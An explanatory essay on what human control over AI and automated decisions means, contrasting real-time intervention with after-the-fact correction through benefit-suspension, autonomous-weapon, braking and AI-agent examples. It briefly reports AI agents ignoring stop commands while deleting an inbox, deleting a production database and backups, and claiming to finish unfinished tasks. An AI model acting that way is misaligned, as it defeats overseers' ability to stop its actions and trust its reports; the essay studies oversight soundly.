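# Control over AI decisions at the moment of action and after the fact

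## What it means to control an AI decision, and when

Control over an AI decision is, roughly, the power to make that decision come out differently. Public bodies, companies and private people now let AI systems make or shape many decisions, such as which benefit claims to investigate, which scans a radiologist should read first and which files a coding assistant may delete. Lawmakers and engineers tend to respond to worries about mistakes by demanding "human control" or "human oversight", but those phrases cover very different arrangements. A clerk may cancel a decision before it takes effect, a tribunal may reverse it two months later, and a manager may rewrite the rule for next year's cases. Each of these responds to a bad decision, but writers on AI governance disagree over which of them controls it, and the wider public doesn't agree either. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*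 (2026) compared online communities that formed around AI agents and found that people in all of them invoked "human control" without a shared meaning. Where people deployed agents, they meant limits on what an agent may do, while in more social forums they meant legitimacy, identity and accountability.

### The benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system to find claims that no longer meet the rules. The system suspends 1,000 payments a month, 50 of them (5%) wrongly because of one faulty rule. Each suspension takes effect 24 hours after the system issues it. A claimant who appeals gets the money back 60 days after the decision. After the third month, the office finds the faulty rule and changes it.

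By then the system has wrongly suspended 150 people. If all of them appeal, each goes 59 days without payment, a total of 8,850 days. Because an appeal takes 60 days, about 100 of them are still waiting for their money when the office changes the rule.

The numbers in a real case were worse than in this invented one. In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, began a full rollout of a scheme that compared its records with Home Office travel data and stopped payments to families who seemed to have left the country. The scheme matched data automatically and was simpler than most of what is now called AI. The National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending auditor, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC opened new enquiries until October, then paused to deal with emerging problems. By April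 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 claims it had suspended were eligible, or about 14,000 families, according to the NAO's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC could not tell the NAO how long it had taken, on average, to restore a payment.

### Who holds control, and when it operates

Discussions of control often merge the question of who holds it, a person or an institution, with the question of whether it operates before, during or after the decision. Who holds control doesn't reliably determine how quickly it operates, though it is easy to picture a person ready to press a button and an institution working slowly through tribunals and inquiries.

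An individual can be too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a director of alignment at Meta who watched an AI agent begin to delete her Gmail inbox. She sent stop commands from her phone, repeatedly, and the agent carried on. By the time she had reached her computer and killed the process, more than 200 emails were gone for good. She had seen the problem and had every right to stop it, and she lacked only a command that worked in time. The case belongs to a collection of 695 publicly reported incidents. In 60 of them, by the researchers' coding, people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect, and 54 of those 60 involved agents that worked largely on their own. (The counts describe what reached the public record. They don't show how often such failures happen.)

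An institution can intervene before a decision takes effect. During a pilot in 2024, HMRC compared its travel matches with payroll tax records before it opened an enquiry. The NAO reports that this check removed 12% of the matches, and that HMRC kept paying those families as normal. Because the check came before any payments were suspended, no official had to notice a particular family's case in time.

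Institutional control ordinarily means control that an organisation holds through its roles, rules and authority, without specifying when that control operates. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly. It defines technical control by whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, and institutional control by whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. A stop button in the benefits office's software would provide technical control. But if staff could press it only with approval from a committee that meets on Thursdays, the office would lack institutional control for most of the week.

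Who has control also depends on what the holder is trying to do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the holder can be one mind or a collective. Control is therefore always relative to a holder and a level. The benefits office may be firmly in control of its fraud budget in the same month that a claimant loses control of the rent. The definition also shifts the focus away from individual suspensions. An office that reliably met its goal of keeping wrongful suspensions under 1% would be in control of that goal even if nobody there had ever stopped a suspension in progress.

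### The intervention deadline

Every outcome has an intervention deadline, the last moment at which someone can still change it. We can't say when the deadline falls in a given case until we specify which outcome we mean.

The deadline for controlling a wrongful benefit suspension depends on which outcome the control is meant to prevent. If the outcome is the decision itself, the deadline passes when the system issues it, and only an earlier measure, such as a better rule, a test or a required signature, could have prevented it. If the outcome is the suspension taking effect, the deadline falls 24 hours later, and a caseworker who opens the file that afternoon can still stop it. If the outcome is the harm that follows, the deadline depends on the household. A claimant with two months' savings may get through to the appeal on day 60 with little more than worry. For a claimant whose landlord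 acts on day 40, the appeal comes 20 days late, even though it restores the full benefit.

The rule change after month three likewise comes too late for the 150 people the system has already cut off, but it stops the system from cutting off another 50 in month four.

American constitutional law has a well-known argument about where to put this deadline. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are owed a hearing before the authorities end their payments, with proper notice and a chance to present evidence in person. Justice Brennan wrote, in a passage reprinted by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice (NCLEJ), that ending aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". For someone with no other income, the harm starts almost as soon as the payments stop, so a later remedy comes too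 late to prevent the harm that matters most.

Institutions can also move the deadline. After the reports of wrongful suspensions, HMRC announced that it would contact parents before suspending payments and give them a month to confirm that they still lived in the country, according to the news site The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. Families who would once have learned of a suspension from a missing payment now have about a month to prevent it by replying. By contrast, one coding agent in the collection of Wang and colleagues deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, so there was formally a deadline for stopping it, but nobody could have met it.

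Therefore, if the outcome in question is the action taking effect, stopping the action can prevent that outcome but reversing it cannot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in "interruptibility", which it defines as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. This is a sensible engineering target, since operators want all four abilities. But an office that could only reverse suspensions on day 60 would have one part of interruptibility and could not prevent any missed payments.

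### In the loop and on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the most exact account of how a human relates to an automated decision. It uses a causal picture in place of the spatial one suggested by "in the loop" and "on the loop", terms that engineers and lawyers have long used, often loosely.

A human is in the loop of a decision process, like a gate, if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop, like a switch, if the process produces outputs by default without that person's contribution, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override an output or the process itself. "By default" means when nobody outside the process steps in.

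A crude way to tell the two apart is to suppose that the whole staff of the benefits office stays at home for a week. The suspensions still take effect, each one 24 hours after the system issues it, so no human is in the loop. A human may be on the loop, but only if somebody can see the pending suspensions and cancel them. The British Department for Work and Pensions describes a different arrangement in its own trial, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. A machine learning model helps to pick out claims for review, but staff decide whether to change a payment, so no payment would change if they stayed at home.

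The classification depends on how one divides up the process. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic by itself, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for rerouting. The department's trial may be similar. Staff are in the loop for changes to a payment, but whether they are also in the loop for choosing whom to review depends on how far they simply work down the model's list. Being chosen is a burden in itself, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the reviews, found that only 21% of them identify a payment error.

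A person in the loop may not exercise judgment, either. If a clerk must approve all 1,000 suspensions and does so by habit, no suspension happens without the clerk, but on Baum and Laux's account the clerk provides no oversight. They count someone as providing oversight only if that person is on the loop, prepared for the role, and able to reduce the risk substantially.

### Three times at which a human can correct

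People on the loop can act at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three forms.

In the synchronous form, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene at once, as the caseworker does when cancelling a pending suspension. In the asynchronous form, a person reviews logs or audits past cases at intervals, and their corrections affect later behaviour, as with the review that finds the faulty rule after month three. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing oversight work, classed its own setting as asynchronous because the staff reviewed the system periodically.

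In the anticipatory form, a person sets limits before the system acts, watches how those limits work, and revises them. The office might instruct the system never to suspend a claimant who has paid payroll tax in the past month. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for the driver to correct, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity. They distinguish this form of control from ordinary design by requiring that the system already be in operation, that the limits suit a particular use of it, and that someone can revisit them in light of experience.

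The taxonomy calls a review asynchronous if it comes after the decision and can only affect later ones. Speed does not matter, although "synchronous" and "real time" suggest seconds. A caseworker who spends 20 hours on a file and then cancels the suspension has changed that suspension, so the review is synchronous. If the office held every suspension for thirty days, a review on day 29 would still be synchronous. A five-second review done a minute after the payment had stopped would be asynchronous. Synchronous review also requires that the suspension go ahead unless the caseworker objects. If it cannot go ahead until the caseworker signs, the caseworker is in the loop.

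This way of sorting cases treats the moment the suspension takes effect as the output. If the output were instead the entry the system made on the file at hour zero, even the 20-hour review would be late. The choice of what counts as the output therefore determines both the deadline for intervening and how a case is classified.

### One decision and the process that makes it

Baum and Laux distinguish between a person who is necessary to a process, meaning to every output it can produce, and a person who is necessary only to one particular output. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Someone in the loop is necessary to every output, while someone on the loop is necessary to none by default but becomes necessary to a particular output by intervening in it.

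Suppose the caseworker looks at two pending suspensions, cancels the first and lets the second through. The first claimant's payment would have stopped without the caseworker's intervention, while the second suspension would have happened even if the caseworker had been absent. The caseworker could have changed either outcome, and in that sense had the same power over both, but made a causal contribution only to the first.

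Only synchronous intervention can make a person necessary in this way. The auditor corrects the rule after month three, when all 3,000 suspensions have already happened, so none of them depended on the auditor. The official wrote the standing instruction about payroll tax before any of the cases came up. Both act on the decision process that produces suspensions month after month, but Baum and Laux hold that neither acts on any single decision within it.

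Still, a claimant who keeps a payment in month four because the auditor removed the faulty rule does seem to owe that outcome to the auditor, since the payment would otherwise have stopped. Baum and Laux can accept this dependence, because their point is about where the influence enters. The auditor changed the conditions under which the system decides, but took no part in the chain of events behind this claimant's case and probably didn't know the claimant existed. The causal definitions don't settle whether this kind of influence is a lesser form of control or control over a larger object.

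### Control and its neighbours

Control is the ability to change what happens. In its narrowest form, it lets a person or body change a particular decision while the outcome is still open. This can be called "event-time control", though most authors call it real-time or synchronous control. Post-hoc correction is any response once the outcome is no longer open, such as a reversal, compensation, an apology or a new rule.

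Oversight means watching, reviewing or governing a system, with or without the power to change a decision in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that requires both deliberate monitoring and intervention. It distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system to prevent future harm. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight by time and function. Control is operational and comes before or during the action, while oversight comes afterwards or belongs to governance. The paper classes an appeal against an automated judgment as remedial oversight.

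They also admit that the boundary can shift depending on how the system is defined. A factory line with a quality inspector at the end can be described as an automated process with separate oversight, or as one larger system with a human in the loop. Similarly, counting the appeals body as part of the benefits office's system makes its correction on day 60 an internal step, but the claimant still goes 59 days without money.

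Accountability means that someone must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. People and organisations can remain accountable even when they lack control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves three hundred proposed account freezes a day, and concludes that the organisation is still accountable for the frozen accounts under European data protection law.

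Institutional learning is a lasting change in an organisation's rules, systems or practice, based on lessons from an earlier case. It has long been linked to control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the work of supervising an automated process into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this sequence to AI agents. On this view, what the supervisor learns from one run is part of how they control the next.

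People can agree that the benefits office returned the money on appeal and that its new rule spared the claimants in month four, yet still disagree about whether the office ever had control over its system's decisions. It could not stop the 150 wrongful suspensions in time, but it repaired them and learned from them.

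## The view that control can be exercised in advance

Some philosophers think that people who understand a system well enough and set its limits before it runs can control what it does, even if they cannot interrupt it. If the benefits office instructs its system never to suspend anyone who has paid payroll tax in the past month, a claimant who did pay keeps her money without any official stepping in. On a strict view of control, someone controls a decision only if they have the knowledge, authority, means and time to change it, all at once, before its outcome is fixed. That makes it natural to look for those conditions just before that point, here in the 24 hours when a caseworker can still cancel a suspension, but these philosophers think we can look earlier.

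### The demand for control over each attack

The dispute grew out of a debate about weapons. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets by comparing sensor readings with a target profile. The operator may not know what it will strike, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called on states to start negotiating binding prohibitions and controls at a conference in Geneva that November. The states agreed on less, giving government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

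In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues against the demand for human control, which he calls a "ban in disguise". He traces the demand to 2013, when Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and asked for it over "individual attacks". Human Rights Watch asked for the same in 2016 and added that control over a whole operation was not enough. Wood's article appeared online on 24 November 2025 and is in the university's repository.

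Wood writes about off-the-loop systems, which no human can guide or override after deployment. If every attack needs a human decision at the time, no off-the-loop weapon can meet the requirement, however well it performs, and neither can many of the anti-missile systems that armed forces already use. The requirement could even rule out weapons with no computer in them, such as anti-tank mines, since the soldier who lays one can't choose later which tank sets it off. Wood takes it as obvious that soldiers can use such mines responsibly and under control.

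Wood argues that people exercise control through the decisions they make up to the moment of "no return". For example, if an anti-tank weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, the people who deploy it can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be on their machines but enemy tanks may still be in the field. They can also require several sensors to agree before it fires, or load a list of markings that it must not strike. The hardware limits it too, because a weapon with a range of five miles will not hit a city fifty miles away. Each limit removes some possible outcomes, until the deployer can foresee fairly well what the weapon will do. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. He argues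 that control requires a human only in the policy loop.

On Wood's account, the deployer has this control only if she knows the weapon's weaknesses and the weapon does not keep learning in the field. Wood also denies that having a human present at the decision guarantees control. An analyst who approves every strike a decision-support system recommends, because he trusts its judgment over his own, is present each time but controls nothing, because he has offloaded his will to the machine. The deployer of the anti-tank weapon, by contrast, uses it to extend her own will.

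Wood's argument is more persuasive about control over the weapon than about control over the strike. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but not where the bullets land, and is exercising that control with gross negligence. That seems right about the gun, but people who ask for control over individual attacks are worried about where the bullets land. If the anti-tank weapon does encounter a bulldozer at night, its deployer knowingly accepted that risk, but nobody can now save the driver, who would have had a chance if there had been a working abort command. Wood can accept this, because he needs only the weaker claim that people can have control without an abort command, and some of his opponents seem to agree. He quotes the critic Roff, who wrote an early account of "meaningful human control" with Moyes, as saying that the phrase was never about direct physical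 control of weapons but about processes and rules that humans make and govern.

### Tracking and tracing

The theory behind much of this debate comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The paper builds on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that account, a person controls an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The mechanism is usually somebody's mind, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let it include machines, and so arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

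The first is tracking. The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is counterfactual and adapts Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "there are children at the target". Then:

- if P were true, the system would register that there are children;
- if P were false, it would not;
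- if the relevant people's reasons for acting were different, the system's behaviour would differ to match.

A good success rate doesn't prove tracking. One image classifier seemed to separate wolves from huskies reliably, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking doesn't require perfection, and people have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Tracking also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full meaningful control, because the weapon responds to her reasons even though they are bad.

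The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it. The same person must be in a position to understand both. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and no commander understands those limits, the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though the two groups have all the necessary knowledge between them.

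Tracking and tracing apply at different times. The system must meet the tracking condition when it acts, because its behaviour has to fit the facts and the reasons at that moment, but no human needs to be present. Tracing is a requirement on a human, who can satisfy it long before. The standard example is a drunk driver who cannot control her car when it crashes. We hold her responsible because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off whether the collision avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and the system then prevents him from doing it, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check. If the designers made the check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them.

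Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that control need not be "contiguous in space and time" with its effects. They disagree with Peter Asaro, who insists that a human operator take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. They are closer to Roorda, who argues that a commander who properly follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. But they don't think the procedures suffice. A commander may be unable to judge everything she is required to, including whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off.

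They also argue that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the bad outcome, and reject the idea that it is mainly a way to find someone to blame after an accident. A tribunal that identifies the culpable official a year later has traced something in the everyday sense, but that does not satisfy this condition.

Wood accepts much of this but objects to tracking. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, forgetting that a visiting colleague will fall ill unless the room is warmer. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, yet it is still under his control, even if he can change the setting only in the early morning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the thermostat does track the reason its owner had when he chose the setting, just as the unlawful weapon tracks its commander's. The reply works, but if a system need only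 follow the wishes people had when they set it up, control in advance is easy to get and worth rather little. Requiring the system to respond also to a visitor who arrives at noon would mean that the morning setting isn't enough for control.

### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Tracking also assumes that the relevant reasons favour one option over the others. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that often they don't. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal, as if a coin toss were the rational way to decide. Kozlovski's own example is an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages, who can negotiate or punish. More data and computing power would not reveal the best response, because there may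 be several defensible responses and no single best one.

This is a problem for attempts to make tracking precise. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have proposed ordering reasons by how close they are to the action. In their example, a driver, Lucy, takes the wheel of her self-driving car but fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes over again. Her wish to drive is close to the action, while the concern for safety is more distant and more general. Under their rule, a distant reason takes priority over a close one when they conflict. Here, control set up in advance properly overrides a human who intervenes on the spot. Kozlovski doubts that the method generalises. If it works by giving each reason a value, it needs a common unit, and there may be none for comparing justice with expedience, for example.

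Tracing is also weakened. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A over patient B, the doctor who must answer for the choice may be able to cite A's age. But other factors favoured B, and the reasons on balance did not settle the choice, so A's age doesn't explain why the system recommended A.

Kozlovski presents this as a gap in the theory and leaves it for later work to fill, though he mentions two possible solutions. One is to choose a more precise version of a vague standard. The other, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is for a person to commit to one of the options, which creates a new reason for it. A hospital could do either in advance, for instance by adopting a rule for close cases, and the system could then track that rule. This works only if someone foresaw the close cases. Otherwise, the weights the designers happened to build in determine the decision, and no human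 made the choice at any time. The system could instead hand such cases to a doctor, but if they are as common as Kozlovski thinks, it would have to do so very often.

### A brake that acts before the driver can

Baum and Laux's example of anticipatory control is automatic emergency braking, which is the easiest case for control in advance. A brake that waited for the driver's approval would be useless, and if control required the power to intervene at the moment of braking, every improvement in the brake's reaction time would reduce the driver's control. The driver may, however, be able to adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within a range fixed by law. The driver can then ask whether the limits on the brake's behaviour are right, rather than whether a particular braking was acceptable.

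But the driver chooses the setting without knowing what will be on the road. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a brake assistant in trucks that is supposed to prevent serious rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake even though the truck driver can see the car and doesn't want to brake. A less sensitive setting would presumably avoid some of these false alarms, but it might brake too late for a real obstacle.

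*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a general trade-off between prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, and real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control leaves time to deliberate, but the earlier people decide, the less accurately they know the situation. People exercising real-time control can use all the available information, if it reaches them, but may have no time to think about it.

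How much this matters depends on how much the early decision leaves open. In the researchers' examples, a guided torpedo only carries out a decision that humans made when they launched it. Deploying a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature leaves more open, and deploying an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves still more. At some point the machine is making the decision, though the researchers say nobody can define that point exactly. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

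The truck's brake assistant could combine the two. The intervenability paper proposes a button that pauses the assistant for a preset time, after which the assistant switches back on. People avoid emergency stops because restarting a system is slow and expensive, so they tend to let a process run even when they doubt it. A short pause causes little disruption, and a driver approaching a busy junction could press the button when the merging traffic is already in view.

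An automatic emergency brake can work without a human at the moment of action because its designers can foresee nearly everything relevant to its decision. If there is an obstacle, the driver would nearly always want the car to stop. The official who writes the rules for benefit claims can't foresee a case like that of a claimant who went abroad for a funeral and came back, but a caseworker has the file and 24 hours to read it. It would be a mistake to remove the caseworker because drivers manage without a veto over their brakes.

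### Setting the terms for an AI agent

AI agents are a harder case because they act quickly, like the brake, and in situations as varied as the benefit claims. The account of anticipatory oversight by Baum and colleagues gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approves each action, she may as well do the work herself. Even with a veto over every refusal, she could miss a harm that appears only across many of them. The agent has a decent reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice and whose supervision she cares about.

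They propose that she write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states the purposes the agent should pursue, the actions and data that are off limits, the considerations it should weigh where the rules don't settle what to do, and the situations in which it must stop and ask her. She then lets the agent work, inspects what it did against the agenda, revises the agenda and starts again. Much of the first version comes from the obligations of her roles, such as her institution's confidentiality rules, and inspection reveals commitments she hadn't thought to write down. She can still intervene while the agent works, and the agenda determines in advance when the agent should ask her to.

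For this to count as oversight, the agent's behaviour has to change when the agenda changes, which is the tracking condition again. Baum and colleagues add three requirements for the technology:

- It must be able to express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, and not only as a flat list of rules.
- It must keep records that a person with limited time can read against the agenda.
- It must put her revisions into effect reliably, and soon enough for the next inspection to test them.

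They say people should defer deploying a high-risk system that can't meet these requirements. They also think the record of deployed agents suggests that the requirements are not currently met. Their evidence includes a study in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. So they argue that control in advance is possible, but their account gives little support to those who already rely on it for high-risk agents.

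This view also covers harms that nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that people also have a prior opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. If the agent leaks a confidential draft in a way that no earlier case suggested, the group leader had no opportunity to respond in that situation, but she did have an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks. She therefore owes an explanation even if she deserves no blame. This claim concerns who must answer for the leak and doesn't show that she could have stopped it.

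These measures could create an illusion of control. A well-kept agenda and a regular inspection schedule look like control whether or not they affect the agent, and an organisation can maintain both just to satisfy a regulator. Baum and colleagues concede this risk. They reply that an agenda written as real reasons is visibly different from a compliance document, that reading the agent's conduct as a whole differs from merely keeping records, and that the person in charge remains answerable however diligently she filled in the forms. They say these features don't prevent the illusion but make it possible to identify.

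That reply is modest, and it depends on somebody looking. A more direct test follows from the tracking condition, which is to change the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the agenda was never controlling the agent. The account covers only a single human principal, and the paper says it would need further work to cover institutions, which would include the benefits office.

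### Why earlier limits differ from later repair

Someone who accepts this may seem forced to concede that control can also be exercised after the fact. If the official who wrote the payroll rule controls a decision made months later without seeing it, then a gap in time does not rule out control. By the same reasoning, the tribunal that restores a payment on day 60 would seem to control the suspension too.

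Causes come before their effects, so an earlier limit can help determine a decision, whereas a later repair can change only what follows. Without the payroll rule, the claimant it protected would have lost her payment, but the suspension on day one would have happened with or without the tribunal. Even when officials take more care because they expect a review, the influence comes from their expectation, which they have before they decide.

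Baum and Laux say that anticipatory control shapes the space in which decisions fall, while a later audit shapes future rounds. For any given decision, then, the limit comes before and the audit after, even though their taxonomy treats both as acting on the decision process. The same act can come before some decisions and after others, as the office's change to the faulty rule did. Anyone who believes in control in advance should say that the office controlled the decisions that came after the change. It would take a separate argument to show that the change also gave the office control over the 150 wrongful suspensions before it.

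The strict view can therefore drop the requirement that control be exercised at the moment of action, while still requiring that someone had the necessary knowledge and power before the outcome was fixed. It can also require that the same person had both. If an engineer knew in March that the rule was faulty, and a manager could have changed it in June but never heard from the engineer, neither had control, and they didn't have it jointly. The tracing condition gives the same result. Moving the conditions earlier makes the knowledge harder to get, because the caseworker has to understand one file, while the rule-writer has to anticipate thousands.

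The faulty rule in the benefits office was a limit that somebody set in advance. If testing the rule on old claims would have exposed the fault, the office had a way to control those 150 suspensions and did not use it. If no test would have exposed the fault, and no caseworker could have spotted the error within 24 hours, the office did not control the suspensions on the strict view, no matter how promptly it paid the money back.

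## The view that institutions control through correction and learning

A defender of the benefits office could object that this verdict is based on judging each suspension separately, although the office never made them that way. It ran a process that issued 1,000 suspensions a month, and it changed that process when the results revealed a fault. If control belongs to the process, then correcting mistakes afterwards is one way the office exercises it.

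A thermostat turns on the heating only after the room has become too cold, yet hardly anyone would deny that it controls the temperature. This makes it plausible that institutions can also exercise control by correcting errors after they occur, and it challenges the view that a response to a past error can never be control.

### How a feedback loop works

The thermostat works through a feedback loop, in which the results of one action guide the next. Chin and colleagues trace the idea to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1948 work. They divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. The management scholars Robert Anthony and Vijay Govindarajan also include an "assessor", which compares what is happening with what should happen.

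In the benefits office, staff do the sensing by counting the appeals that claimants win. They compare that number with a target, say at most 10 wrongful suspensions per 1,000. If the number is too high, a manager decides which rule to change and how, and engineers intervene by changing it in the system. Staff then count again to find out whether the change helped. Without this second count, the office would have made a correction but would not have a loop.

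All of this takes time. The aerospace engineer Nancy Leveson describes several sources of delay in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004): a device may be slow to carry out a command, the process may be slow to respond, and sensors may take readings only at intervals. In the benefits office, the longest delay is in sensing. An appeal takes 60 days, so staff who count only successful appeals learn nothing about the rule until the end of month two. By then the system has wrongly suspended payments to about 100 people, and better work in the later steps could not have lowered that number. The other 50 lose their payments during the month it takes to find the fault and change the rule.

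The number of people harmed before a correction is therefore the number of errors per month multiplied by the length of the loop in months, here 50 × 3 = 150. The office could have shortened the loop by counting appeals as they arrived. Some of those appeals would have been hopeless, but a sudden rise in the first few weeks would have been a reason to look at the files.

### What control requires besides a loop

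A loop is only one of the four things that Chin and colleagues think control requires. They define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, where success is not a foregone conclusion. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because nobody can win it reliably without cheating. Someone who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Similarly, if nearly everyone the benefits system picked out really was ineligible, the office would have few wrongful suspensions whatever it did, so its low error rate would be little evidence of control.

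Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change, which can mean giving up a lower goal to keep control of a higher one. In one of the paper's examples, a tourist runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can still have the holiday by taking another route or booking a later flight, but may lose it by insisting on the original route.

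The control loop must also work, and it won't if it measures the wrong thing. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut, and so overlooks many elderly passengers. The benefits office could make the same mistake by relying on appeals. Suppose only one in five of the people it wrongly suspends appeals. The faulty rule's 50 errors a month then lead to 10 successful appeals, the number the office would expect if 1% of its suspensions were wrong and everyone affected appealed. The office would believe it had met its target.

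A system must also have what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses, and strong enough ones, to deal with whatever its environment does. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard can't keep a room warm, however accurately it measures the temperature. An office that can only pay or suspend a claim has no good response to an unclear file, and it would gain variety if it could also write to the claimant for evidence. Chin and colleagues count only what a system will actually do, not everything it could do. If managers forbid staff to send such letters, the ability to send them adds nothing to the office's control.

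Variety also has a time dimension. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year has a complete loop but doesn't control the room. Correction therefore counts as control only when the loop is fast enough for the particular goal. A three-month loop may be fast enough to control the office's annual error rate, but it is far too slow to protect a claimant whose landlord acts on day 40.

Finally, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. If a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for each parcel they scan at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcels and keep them. A benefits office that rewarded its fraud team for the number of suspensions would invite similar abuse. The office could respond with stricter rules, but Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment usually reduces variety. Requiring a caseworker to follow the rules to the letter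 prevents her from abusing her discretion, but also from using it in cases the rules don't cover.

### Correcting an error and revising the rule behind it

Research on organisations has long drawn a related distinction between pursuing a goal better and changing the goal. In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön call these "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning. In single-loop learning, people find and correct errors but keep the organisation's underlying norms and objectives, much as an ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without evaluating whether that is the right temperature. In double-loop learning, they also revise the norms and objectives that led to the errors.

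When the benefits office pays a claimant back, it corrects one mistake, and it could do so 150 times without learning anything. Replacing the faulty rule is a lasting change, but it may still be single-loop learning. The office gets better at choosing which doubtful payments to stop, but it still stops them before hearing from the claimant. Asking whether it should stop anyone's money before hearing from them would be double-loop learning. HMRC's decision to contact parents first looks like this deeper kind of change.

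A more accurate rule can reduce the number of people the office wrongly suspends, but it can't shorten the 59 days that each person still wrongly suspended goes without money, because that delay comes from the policy of suspending first.

### Control as a property of the whole organisation

Leveson gives the best engineering argument for locating control in an organisation. Investigators usually explain an accident as a chain of events that begins with a broken part or someone's mistake. Leveson objects that the starting point of the chain is arbitrary, and that investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop looking for earlier causes once they find a suitable person.

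Some accidents happen even though every component works as specified. One happened at a chemical plant in England, where the programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test a valve's reliability by examining the valve alone, but must know the plant around it to judge whether it is safe.

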